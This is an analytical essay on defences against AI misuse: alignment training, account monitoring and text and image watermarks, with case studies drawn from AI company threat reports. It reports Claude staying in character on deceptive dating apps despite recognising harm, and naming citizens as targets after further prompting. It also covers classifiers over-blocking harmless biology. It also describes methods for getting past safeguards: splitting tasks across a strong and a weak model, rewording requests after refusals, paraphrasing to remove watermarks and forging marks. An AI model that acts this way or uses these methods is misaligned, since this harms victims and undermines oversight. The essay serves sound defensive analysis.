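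These are good results, though the testers were working with the developer and had limited time. The results also measure the training and the classifiers together, so they can't show how much the refusals contributed. Anthropic does not expect the classifiers to be perfectly robust, but says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, meaning one that is easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, effective across many tasks and available on a model that adds a lot to the attacker's abilities. It says the same of Fable 5. A jailbreak can therefore fall short of critical and still be serious enough for a government to restrict the model.

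Bengio and colleagues reported an often-cited figure in November 2025: sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. The figure is for prompt injection, which *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes from jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, an attacker gets the model to treat the attacker's text as instructions, for example by planting it in a web page that somebody else's agent will visit, so the customer may be the victim. The models behind the figure also date from April 2024 to July 2025. Anthropic has since reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most resistant model yet on an outside benchmark for injections hidden in material such as web pages.

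A jailbreak's success rate means little without the number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches one half when *p* is only about 7%. A safeguard that stops 93 attempts in 100 would therefore fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. Real tries aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and a provider can close the account after a few attempts, so the actual chance could be higher or lower.

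### An email for marketing or for fraud

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a large part of misuse would remain even if developers fixed every jailbreak, because it doesn't require one.

Their main example is phishing. A typical phishing email mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link or open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link or the contents of the attachment, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. A marketing department could ask for the same email in the same words, so a model can avoid writing phishing emails of this kind only by refusing to write such emails for anybody.

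Whether an output does harm often depends on how somebody uses it, and the user, who knows the intended use, decides what to tell the model. So for some requests the model lacks the information it needs to decide correctly whether to help, and more training can't supply it. A very intelligent ghostwriter who received the same request by post would have the same difficulty.

Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument to disinformation. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. A propagandist could therefore ask a scrupulously honest model for accurate news summaries, then add the misleading context.

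They allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse every request for them without knowing the purpose. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They added that many developers are still willing to refuse all nude images. When a model can't separate good uses from bad, the developer can still choose a blanket refusal, and the choice depends on how much legitimate use it would block. Most customers would lose little from a ban on nude images, but a ban on emails would make the product nearly useless.

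The essay is most out of date on biology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that information on making pathogens was readily available online, that the laboratory work was the hard part, and that a model could be certain not to help a bioterrorist only by refusing all bioengineering requests. By September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Refusing matters more when the model's help would be more useful. But as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, safeguards also stopped harmless biology. Anthropic's classifiers blocked so much of it that the company had to remove most of the blocks, and it still bars general users from whole areas of legitimate research.

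Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in alignment training, but they want the main defences against misuse to be where attacks reach their targets. Examples are email scanners and lists of dangerous links, which work equally well on phishing emails that people write without AI.

### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

An attacker can also hide a harmful purpose by dividing up the work. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt studied an attacker with access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that doesn't. The attacker gives the strong model the difficult but innocent parts of the task and uses the weak one for the easy, harmful parts. In their experiments, the combination succeeded far more often than either model by itself. Every answer from the strong model was acceptable, so testing that model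 alone would not have revealed the risk.

David Glukhov and co-authors generalised the problem in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, also from 2024. They measure how much closer a set of answers brings an attacker to knowledge that the model is supposed to withhold. Each answer can obey the rules even if together they leak a great deal. A developer could limit the leakage, but honest users often need the same information, so a tighter limit makes the model less useful.

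The Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1 shows the problem in a current model. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. One was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had divided an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and they never told Fable the target or the overall aim. Six of the ten produced no working attack. The other four did, each time with a weaker model supplying the crucial harmful steps.

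Anthropic notes that these successes took a lot of manual work and applied only to the particular tasks, and it expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. If so, Fable added little. But Anthropic does not report a run in which the weaker model worked alone. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt made that comparison with older models and found that the strong model's help mattered a lot. The Fable test also used publicly documented flaws, for which a weaker model might find plenty of help elsewhere. The result could be worse for an attack that nobody has published.

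### Can more context close the gap?

One reply is that models can now weigh context beyond a single sentence. An agent may have access to the user's files, the target of the work and everything it has already done for that user, which can expose a careless attacker. When the Trajectory Labs testers stated their objective, the safeguards blocked the request. A fraudster who asks one agent to write the email, build the fake login page and send the messages gives it the evidence that the model in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, asked only to write an email, lacks. Context can also make an ordinary instruction dangerous. Natanzi and Tang observe that the same text may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but harmful in an agent that can alter a database.

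Looking at the context is less useful against a careful attacker, because the user supplies most of it. Anyone can easily claim to be a nurse or an authorised security tester, and if the model believes a false claim, looking at the context hasn't helped. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Training can make a model more suspicious of such claims, but it will then refuse more requests from real testers. Access controls should therefore be used to check them.

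Providers can look beyond one conversation, and here Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with their critics. They think it is much easier to judge an account after hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives. An investigator can take time and may be able to match the requests to a past attack, such as a disinformation campaign on social media. The prospect of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. In the Trajectory Labs case, somebody comparing the sessions would have had a better chance of working out the aim than a classifier that saw one request at a time.

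Reviewing whole accounts can miss an attacker who spreads the parts of a task over several accounts or companies, or who runs the weaker model on a private computer where nobody keeps logs. It is impossible under zero data retention, and where a provider does keep records, it means examining the work of many innocent customers. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well such monitoring worked. Anthropic's report on the operations it disrupted shows that monitoring catches some attackers, but not how many it misses. Monitoring helps least with small jobs, because a fraudster who needs one convincing email can request it from a new account and never come back.

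## What can a watermark prove, and what can it not?

If a provider watermarks its model's text, anyone with access to the detector can test a fraudster's email for the watermark, even when monitoring missed the fraudster. The result's strength as evidence depends on how the provider embedded the watermark and how people have since changed the text.

### Counting green words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to bias that draw so that only somebody with a secret key can detect the bias.

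Before each token, their software combines the key with the preceding few tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The split looks random, but the green list always holds a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ. The software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model then samples the next token as usual. The lists change at every step, so "bank" may be green after one word and red after another, and the text reads like ordinary prose.

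The bonus multiplies a green token's weight in the draw by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If all tokens were equally likely and a quarter were green, this bonus would raise the green share of the text from 25% to about 71%. In real text, one token is often the obvious choice, so the actual share is lower.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens, *g*, in a text of *T* tokens, and computes

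z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. So z is how many standard deviations the count lies above γT.

When γ is 0.25, a text of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) written without the key has about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If the detector counts 110, z is about 9.8, and chance is not a plausible explanation. If somebody then rewords the text and only 65 green tokens remain, the count is still 15 more than expected, but z is only about 2.4. A detector with a threshold of 4, which takes 75 green tokens, finds the original and misses the reworded version.

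At that threshold, a detector would flag about 32 in a million unmarked texts if the counts followed a bell curve. For texts of 200 tokens, the exact figure is nearer 60. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the reworded text but also flag more than 20,000 in every million unmarked texts. Other watermarks use different scores but have the same trade-off.

The formula also assumes that every token is an independent draw. If a song lyric repeats a line thirty times and the line happens to contain many green tokens, the detector counts the same coincidence thirty times. Detectors can avoid this by counting each distinct sequence of tokens once.

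### Marks that keep the model's own probabilities

The green-list bonus can make a model less accurate. Suppose the model gives 99% probability to the correct date, which is red, and 1% to wrong dates, which are green. A bonus of 2 raises the chance of a wrong date from 1% to about 7%.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a way around this in 2022. A model already needs random numbers to choose its tokens, so the provider can compute those numbers from a key and the preceding tokens without changing the probabilities. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published by the French AI company Mistral on 2 December 2026, explains the idea with coin tosses. A computer generates heads and tails from a secret number. The sequence looks fair, but anyone who knows the number can reproduce it. An ordinary coin would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching twelve of those tosses.

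In Aaronson's version, known as the Gumbel method, the key assigns each candidate token a number *u* between 0 and 1. If the model gives the token probability *p*, the software computes u^(1/p) and picks the token with the highest result. Over many different contexts, each token still wins exactly as often as the model intended. (The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which adds random numbers from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities.)

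Winning tokens tend to have high values of *u*, which the detector checks for. In text written without the key, *u* averages 1/2. For a winning token it averages 1/(1 + *p*), which is 2/3 for a choice between two equally likely tokens. For a token the model was certain to write, *p* is 1 and the average is also 1/2, so the token provides no evidence.

Because the key determines every choice, the same prompt can produce the same answer each time. Mistral restores some variety by keeping several sets of keys and picking one at random for each request. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, limits how much of the model's randomness the key can remove. In *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 樊 (2026) relays an example from Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical paper, in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70% and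 half lower it to 30%. Averaged over the keys, the chance is still 50%, and with any single key the model can still write either word.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) proved in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* that this extra freedom makes the mark harder to detect in edited text. For long texts, they assume that the share of tokens still carrying the mark shrinks as n^(−p), where *n* is the length, and that the model's uncertainty about each token shrinks as n^(−q). A Gumbel mark stays detectable while 2p + q is below 1, but a basic textGrain mark stays detectable only while p + q is below 1/2. With q at 0.2 and a text of 10,000 tokens, and ignoring constant factors, the mark has to survive in about 2.5% of tokens for Gumbel and 6.3% for textGrain. This weakness comes from a detail of how OpenAI built the scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built another scheme that preserves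 as much randomness and remains detectable in cases where textGrain doesn't.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which several companies now use in some form, runs a small tournament for each token. The trade publication Practical Ecommerce repeats an example from Google's Gemini in which the model, completing "my favorite tropical fruit is", gives mango a 50% chance, lychee 30%, papaya 15% and durian 5%.

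The software draws the contestants from those probabilities, so mango may appear more than once. Suppose it draws mango, lychee, mango and papaya. It then uses the key and the preceding words to give each fruit a score of 0 or 1. In the first match, lychee scores 1 and mango 0, so lychee wins. In the second, mango and papaya both score 0, and a random choice makes mango the winner. The final uses new scores, with 1 for mango and 0 for lychee, so the model writes "mango". A detector with the key later recalculates the scores of the words in the text, and marked text contains more 1s than chance would produce.

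According to Google's *SynthID* page for developers, each round needs its own key, and the scores depend by default on sequences of five tokens. Longer sequences make an unaltered mark easier to detect, but changing one word then spoils the scores of more of the words around it. To test whether users noticed the mark, Google DeepMind compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for marked and unmarked Gemini answers and found no statistically significant difference.

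### Why facts, code and short messages carry little signal

A watermark can be embedded only where the model could reasonably have written something else. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", after which the only right word is "Mathematica", so the watermarking key cannot affect the choice. Code often leaves no choice either, because a different term can break the program, so the mark sits mainly in arbitrary choices such as the wording of comments. When Claude only corrects somebody's grammar, the mark can attach only to the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

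Watermarks are also harder to detect in shorter texts, because in the green-list formula z grows with the square root of the number of tokens if the green share stays the same. At the 55% green share of the text with 110 green tokens out of 200, a 50-token message would score 4.9 and a 25-token message only about 3.5, which is below the threshold. A fake delivery notice sent by text message could easily be that short.

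OpenAI's results for textGrain show the same pattern. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false-positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Mistral reports detecting 91–95% of watermarked 256-token outputs while flagging 0.1% of unmarked text, a better result than it found for comparable versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain. Mistral ran that comparison itself, on unedited text.

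### What a positive or negative result means

A positive result is evidence that the provider's model produced some of the wording, but it doesn't show how much of the text the model wrote or that the ideas were the model's. For example, Claude marks its translations because it chooses every word of them, so a reporter who writes an article in Arabic and has Claude translate it will get marked text. If someone then changes one sentence of a marked article from true to false, a detector would probably still find the mark, even though the model didn't write the false sentence.

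The marks that OpenAI and Anthropic now use don't identify the customer, although a provider could design one that did. A mark also doesn't show whether the content is accurate or whether anyone misused it.

A negative result supports much less than a positive one, and it does not show that a person wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, translation, a very short passage and mixing with other writing among the possible reasons for a negative result. With some older Claude models, the mark may also be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Each company's detector looks only for that company's key, so a negative result from OpenAI's detector does not rule out Claude, Gemini or a model with no watermark.

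In OpenAI's editing test, the detector found 92% of watermarked 400-token passages before any changes and 17% after 25% of the words were replaced with synonyms. A magazine might receive 1,000 submissions of that length, 100 of them from ChatGPT with the watermark on. If nobody had edited those 100, the detector would find about 92 of them and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900. About 91% of the flagged submissions would then be watermarked.

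If all 100 had instead gone through the heavier editing, the detector would find 17 and still wrongly flag 9 others, so about a third of the flagged writers would be innocent. Of the 974 submissions that passed, 83, or 8.5%, would have come from ChatGPT. The editor already knew that 10% of all submissions did, so they would learn almost nothing from a clean result.

False positives also add up as people test more text. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024, when it had built a text watermark but not released it, according to The Decoder. It also worried about people who use ChatGPT to improve their English, because a teacher or employer could treat them unfairly even if the positive result was correct. The Next Web (2026) pointed out in August that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates for its mark. Anthropic's marking page still gives none, so nobody outside the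 company can do the magazine's calculation for Claude.

A watermark is more practical than checking whether the provider's model would have written the same words. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, explains on his blog that far more texts look like something Claude might write than happen to fit a watermark's secret key, so the check would wrongly flag many human writers. The provider would also have to run all its models over every submitted text, which would cost too much.

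### Rewriting the text

Rewording is the main threat to a text watermark. In OpenAI's test, swapping 10% of the words for synonyms cut detection from 92% to 66%. A fraudster can use another model to rewrite the whole text in seconds.

*AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) tested whether watermarks would hold up as evidence in court. Paraphrasing removed the SynthID-Text mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. It also removed every detected mark from two green-list schemes, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' original and a variant called Unigram. But before paraphrasing, the detectors had found the mark in only 30% of the original scheme's marked texts and 17% of Unigram's. Marks this faint may have been unusually easy to remove.

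Detection fell less in *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which tested a green-list mark designed for models that route each token through only some of their parts. After a small model from another family paraphrased the texts, the detector still found the mark in 35% of one model's texts and 57% of another's. It flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked text. The paraphrases stayed close to the originals, scoring 0.63 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where unrelated texts score 0 and identical ones 1. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt scored only 0.13.

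Whether a watermark can be detected depends on the watermark, the length of the text and how thoroughly somebody rewrites it. A user who pastes a long enough answer unchanged is fairly likely to be caught, but someone who knows about the watermark can usually remove it. Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and adds that it is arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. That question hardly matters for a phishing email, because the victim loses the same money either way.

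Google says SynthID-Text "is not designed to directly stop motivated adversaries from causing harm". Shortly after Anthropic announced its watermark, a developer released a tool that he says removes it, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow.

### Forging a mark

Spoofing means making content carry a watermark when the watermarked model did not write it. A forger could use this to blame an AI company for a libel, or to make a genuine document look machine-written. The false-positive rate measures how often unmarked text resembles marked text by accident, so it doesn't capture the risk of deliberate forgery.

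*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker can learn enough from a model's answers to forge or remove the watermarks of leading text schemes. The attack cost less than $50 and succeeded more than 80% of the time on average. Providers have newer schemes now, but the attack shows that keeping a key secret isn't always enough, because the marked text itself reveals information about the watermark.

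In *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2026) tested removal and forgery attacks on watermarks for image generators that build a picture piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. They used up to 1,000 images per attack. Three of the four schemes adapt the green-list method to pieces of an image. Attackers could usually remove those marks with little loss of quality, without having the generator or the key. They could forge them only if they had the exact software component that the detector uses to read an image.

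The fourth scheme, BitMark, had the opposite weakness. It withstood attempts at removal, but Müller and colleagues could forge it. In one example, they altered a real photograph of a frog so slightly that it looked almost the same. BitMark's detector then gave odds of about one in 10^19 that such a strong signal would occur by chance. Chance hadn't produced the signal, but the photograph was still real. A politician could therefore use a forged mark to dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-generated.

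None of the four is the SynthID image watermark that Google and OpenAI use, so the results don't show how well it would hold up. They do suggest that making a watermark hard to remove may also make it easier to copy.

### Signed metadata alongside the watermark

For images, OpenAI uses C2PA metadata as well as a watermark, and signs each metadata record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the record has been altered. To forge an OpenAI record, someone would have to steal its signing key or break the cryptography.

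A signed record also holds more information than a watermark. In an example on OpenAI's *Content provenance* page, the record gives the issuer, the image model and the time of generation to the second. The watermark check on the same image may report only whether it found the mark. But a screenshot or a change of file format can remove the record, and some websites strip metadata from every picture users upload. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company added SynthID in May because a mark in the pixels may survive a screenshot.

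If an image has neither a valid record nor a detectable watermark, OpenAI's checking tool draws no conclusion about where it came from.

Copying text out of a chat window leaves any file metadata behind, so the watermark has to work without it.

### Who may run the detector

A watermark is of little use to a newspaper that can't check it, but a public detector also helps attackers. They can repeatedly edit and test a text or picture until the mark disappears, or adjust a genuine picture until the detector accepts it as marked. Müller and colleagues needed access to the detector only while tuning their BitMark forgery on 100 test cases. After that, they could produce as many forgeries as they liked without it.

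Google lists three options for a company's SynthID-Text detector: keep it private, let people send content to it without releasing it, or publish it for anyone to download. The second option lets the company limit and record queries, but everyone else has to trust its answers. If the company denied that its model wrote a damaging text, nobody outside could test the denial independently.

OpenAI lets anyone check an image or a short audio clip on its website, and developers can do so through an API with strict rate limits. For text, it considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed marks and false positives. Anthropic's text detector is in private preview, open to groups such as regulators, police, fact-checkers, the media and educational organisations, and to some businesses that must check their own Claude output. A bank investigating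 a phishing email would not obviously qualify for either company's text detector.

Cryptographers have looked for marks that anyone can check but only the provider can make, as with digital signatures. *PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) proposes one for images. The generator embeds a statistical mark, then issues a zero-knowledge proof that the mark came from the provider's secret key and belongs to one exact set of pixels. Other people can check this proof without learning the key. An attacker can adjust a picture until it scores high on the statistical test, but still won't have a valid proof for it.

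In Ko and Kim's tests, the statistical check took 0.72 seconds, and they project that issuing a proof would take about 17 seconds. The larger drawback is that any change to the pixels, such as cropping or compression, breaks the link to the proof and leaves only the statistical check, which offers weaker assurance. The person checking also needs the proof and some public data along with the image, and a thief can discard these as easily as C2PA metadata. PP-Mark therefore protects better against forgery than against removal.

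### What companies mark now

OpenAI has attached C2PA records to images since 2024 and extended SynthID to audio on 31 July 2026. Text came last, when OpenAI announced the textGrain rollout on 5 October 2026 in response to EU law. In 2024 it had called getting around its text watermark "trivial" and said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that it was giving priority to images and sound.

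| Company and content | Mark | Where it applies | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, images | C2PA and SynthID | ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Anyone |
| OpenAI, audio | SynthID | Supported audio, including through the API | Anyone |
| OpenAI, text | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | Approved researchers and organisations |
| Anthropic, text | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models worldwide | Eligible organisations |
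| Anthropic, files | C2PA | Supported files that Claude creates or processes | Anyone |

Anthropic watermarks text everywhere because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. It began in August with new models and has since added older ones, back to Claude Opus 3, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. OpenAI decided against a worldwide default for text at launch and said that a regional start would let it learn from real use. A fraudster outside the EU who writes with ChatGPT will therefore usually produce unmarked text, and one who uses OpenAI's API can leave the watermark off.

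### What the law requires

Both companies are responding to Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input.

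The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*, so that grace period has just ended. Providers don't have to mark content they generated before August. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply, and Anthropic counts about 190 signatories, including itself.

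The law doesn't specify how well a mark must survive editing. In a May study, the European Commission (2026) assessed text-marking techniques against five requirements drawn from the article, including resilience to editing, difficulty of forgery, and how easily people can check a mark and interpret the result correctly. The Commission called existing techniques promising, but current text marks survive editing poorly, and companies have restricted access to their detectors partly because people might misinterpret the results. Goedecke reads one of the code's commitments as eventually requiring AI companies to offer free detection to everyone in the EU, which would give attackers the same access as newspapers.

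Requirements differ elsewhere. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to offer detection tools and to put disclosures of origin in generated images, video and audio, but not text. China requires both visible and hidden labels.

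## Which kinds of misuse does each defence cover, and which does none cover?

A watermark can help when harm depends on people not knowing that a model made something. It does almost nothing when the information or action is itself harmful, because a working weapon design or a break-in does the same damage whether or not it is watermarked. The table rates each defence against the six threats. "Slows" means the defence makes misuse harder or less frequent but doesn't reliably stop it.

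| Threat | Access control | Alignment training | Output watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plain harmful request | Slows: bans stop repeat offenders, but a new customer can still ask | Prevents most: the wording reveals the harm | Almost irrelevant: the instructions work with or without a mark |
| B. Jailbreak | Slows: every ban costs the attacker an account | Slows: it resists known tricks until somebody finds a new one | Almost irrelevant: the attacker doesn't care about the mark |
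| C. Dual-use or split-up request | Slows: vetting and account reviews supply facts that the request lacks | Slows a little: it catches people who reveal their aim | Almost irrelevant: the user already knows a model wrote the answer |
| D. Deceptive content | Slows: bans interrupt large operations | Slows: the model refuses open requests for smears, but not ordinary persuasive writing | Helps trace, if the mark survives and somebody checks |
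| E. Altered weights | Prevents, as long as the weights stay private and the provider controls fine-tuning | Almost irrelevant: it is what the attacker removes | Helps trace only if the provider still runs the altered model |
| F. Copying through outputs | Slows: limits and bans raise the cost | Almost irrelevant: most of the requests are ordinary | May help trace: a copy can pick up the original's mark |

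Watermarks are rated low in the first three rows even though they could help trace some misuse. If instructions for a poison appear on a public forum, a watermark in the text could lead the police to the provider, whose logs might identify the customer. But by then anyone could have copied the instructions, and if a poisoner keeps them private, investigators have no text to test.

Even against deceptive content, a watermark can correct only false beliefs about whether AI made it. A generated photograph of a politician taking a bribe makes people believe that a camera recorded the scene, and a watermark can correct that belief. A phishing email deceives its target about who sent it, and a watermark wouldn't help customers tell a bank's genuine emails from fake ones, because the bank may also use AI to write its emails.

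### Propaganda and election manipulation

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains real cases to check these ratings against. The company began watermarking text only in August, near the end of the period the report covers, so whether a watermark could have helped is mostly hypothetical.

In one case, a group linked to an Istanbul technology company used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, targeted voters in all 222 constituencies and fed rewritten articles to a fake news site. The group also produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician. Claude refused several requests, once after identifying a dossier as political defamation, but the group negotiated blander wording and continued. Anthropic's internal detection systems found the account.

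A watermark could have helped somewhat here. The news articles were probably long enough to test for a watermark, and finding one would have cast doubt on the invented reporters named as their authors. It would not have shown that the allegations were false, and the posts from the fake accounts may have been too short to test.

A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, then used software to turn them into audio and video for rural viewers with limited literacy. To detect a text watermark, someone would have had to transcribe the Bengali speech almost word for word and run Anthropic's detector on the transcript. An audio watermark would have been more practical, if the company that supplied the voice had added one.

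In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator wrote pro-Russian scripts for a radio station and told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to act against them, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. A watermark would have had an advantage over a reader looking for signs of machine writing, because Claude's edited text would have carried it too. But radio listeners never saw the scripts, so they could not have checked for one. Anthropic learned of the operation from an outside group that investigates Russian influence.

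OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China. One posed as Americans on X and blamed data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other posted cartoons attacking US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. When asked to design a system for monitoring online opinion, it gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI does not explain how it first noticed the accounts.

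X could have checked the pictures for OpenAI's watermark, but many honest users also post generated cartoons, and readers don't mistake cartoons for photographs. The posters were hiding who they were and where they worked, which the watermark doesn't record. OpenAI also found a related set of fake accounts claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a watermark would not have detected them. OpenAI linked them to the tariff campaign from how the accounts reposted one another's messages.

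Many operations mix generated text with human work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes AI-generated posts that promoted a fake think tank, whose website was full of academic writing copied from other people. A watermark could have marked only the posts. But the posts led OpenAI's investigators to everything else, so identifying a small part of an operation can be valuable.

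Another Russian operation, one of two in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, set up a research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees seem to have done honest research without knowing whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. A watermark on those documents could have mattered a great deal, because a leak loses most of its value once readers know that a model wrote it.

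### Dating apps with invented people

A Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 users, who bought extra messages with in-app coins. About one in four profiles belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid to make video calls, which Claude couldn't do.

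Claude refused almost no requests. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio was deceiving its customers for money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, sometimes after a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character in its replies. Anthropic doesn't say how it found the studio. Most of the accounts belonged to proxy networks, which Anthropic's general checks for account abuse often disrupt.

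This is probably the case where a watermark could have exposed the most, because the fraud depended on customers believing they were talking to people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, or up to 94 per customer on average. One flirtatious message is too short to test for a watermark, but a detector could pool dozens from the same persona.

The customers would not have qualified for access to Anthropic's detector. Apple or Google might have qualified, and could have tested the apps before listing them, but the studio had prepared for inspections by including an interface component that activated only during app store review.

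### A surveillance system for a whole country

In Mali, somebody who was probably an independent consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. Malian law requires a court order before certain records are disclosed, but this person had the court-order check removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number.

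Anthropic reports no refusals in this case and does not say how it found the consultant. It banned the account, which stopped the design work but not the surveillance, because the platform runs local models on local computers.

Alignment training did somewhat better when a request openly described spying on people. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian security units, but it often helped them build surveillance software. It also refused a Chinese user's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control".

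Watermarking does not help when an intelligence service uses a model to write surveillance software and dossiers. The service knows how it got the software, and the people it watches never see the code. Showing that a machine wrote a dossier would not protect the person it describes, because a dossier can get someone arrested whether an officer or a machine wrote it.

### Research for a vaccine or a weapon

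In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed research would look for mutations that help the virus spread and evade immunity. Such work can support better vaccines but can also make the virus more dangerous. Civilian researchers appeared to be involved, although the work would take place at a military institute.

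The block led Anthropic to investigate, and the company found a platform that supplied Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform sent their traffic through the United States and used a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days and later used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

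The classifier blocked every exchange about the application, but Claude later helped edit other documents from the chikungunya research. A watermark might have shown that Claude had worked on those documents, but it could not have shown what the research was for. A government that wanted the research would also have had little reason to check for a watermark.

The classifiers don't block all work of this kind. In about an hour, a customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers let it through because the plan was to weaken the virus by deleting a gene. But knowing which gene disables a host's defences is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that effect. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

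### Guidance software for a rocket

A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write guidance and control software for its weapons programmes, which included a guided rocket and a ballistic missile. The safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by hiding the software's purpose and dividing the work between sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

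Anthropic found the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned its accounts. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude.

A watermark is even less useful in the code for the rocket's flight computer than in most software. Compiling the code discards the comments, which would have carried much of the watermark, and even a perfect watermark would not change the rocket's course.

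A watermark can also be of little help when written messages support a weapons programme. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to draft enquiries to suppliers of European-made equipment in emails that concealed who would receive the goods. Anthropic notes that each request looked mundane. The suppliers would have learned from a watermark only that their correspondent used AI, as many honest buyers do.

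### Why the cases don't show how often the defences work

For its report, Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, and it says the cases are not typical. The report would leave out anyone who asked for malware, was refused and gave up, so the cases probably make alignment training look less effective than it is. It would also leave out operators nobody noticed, which makes monitoring look more effective than it is.

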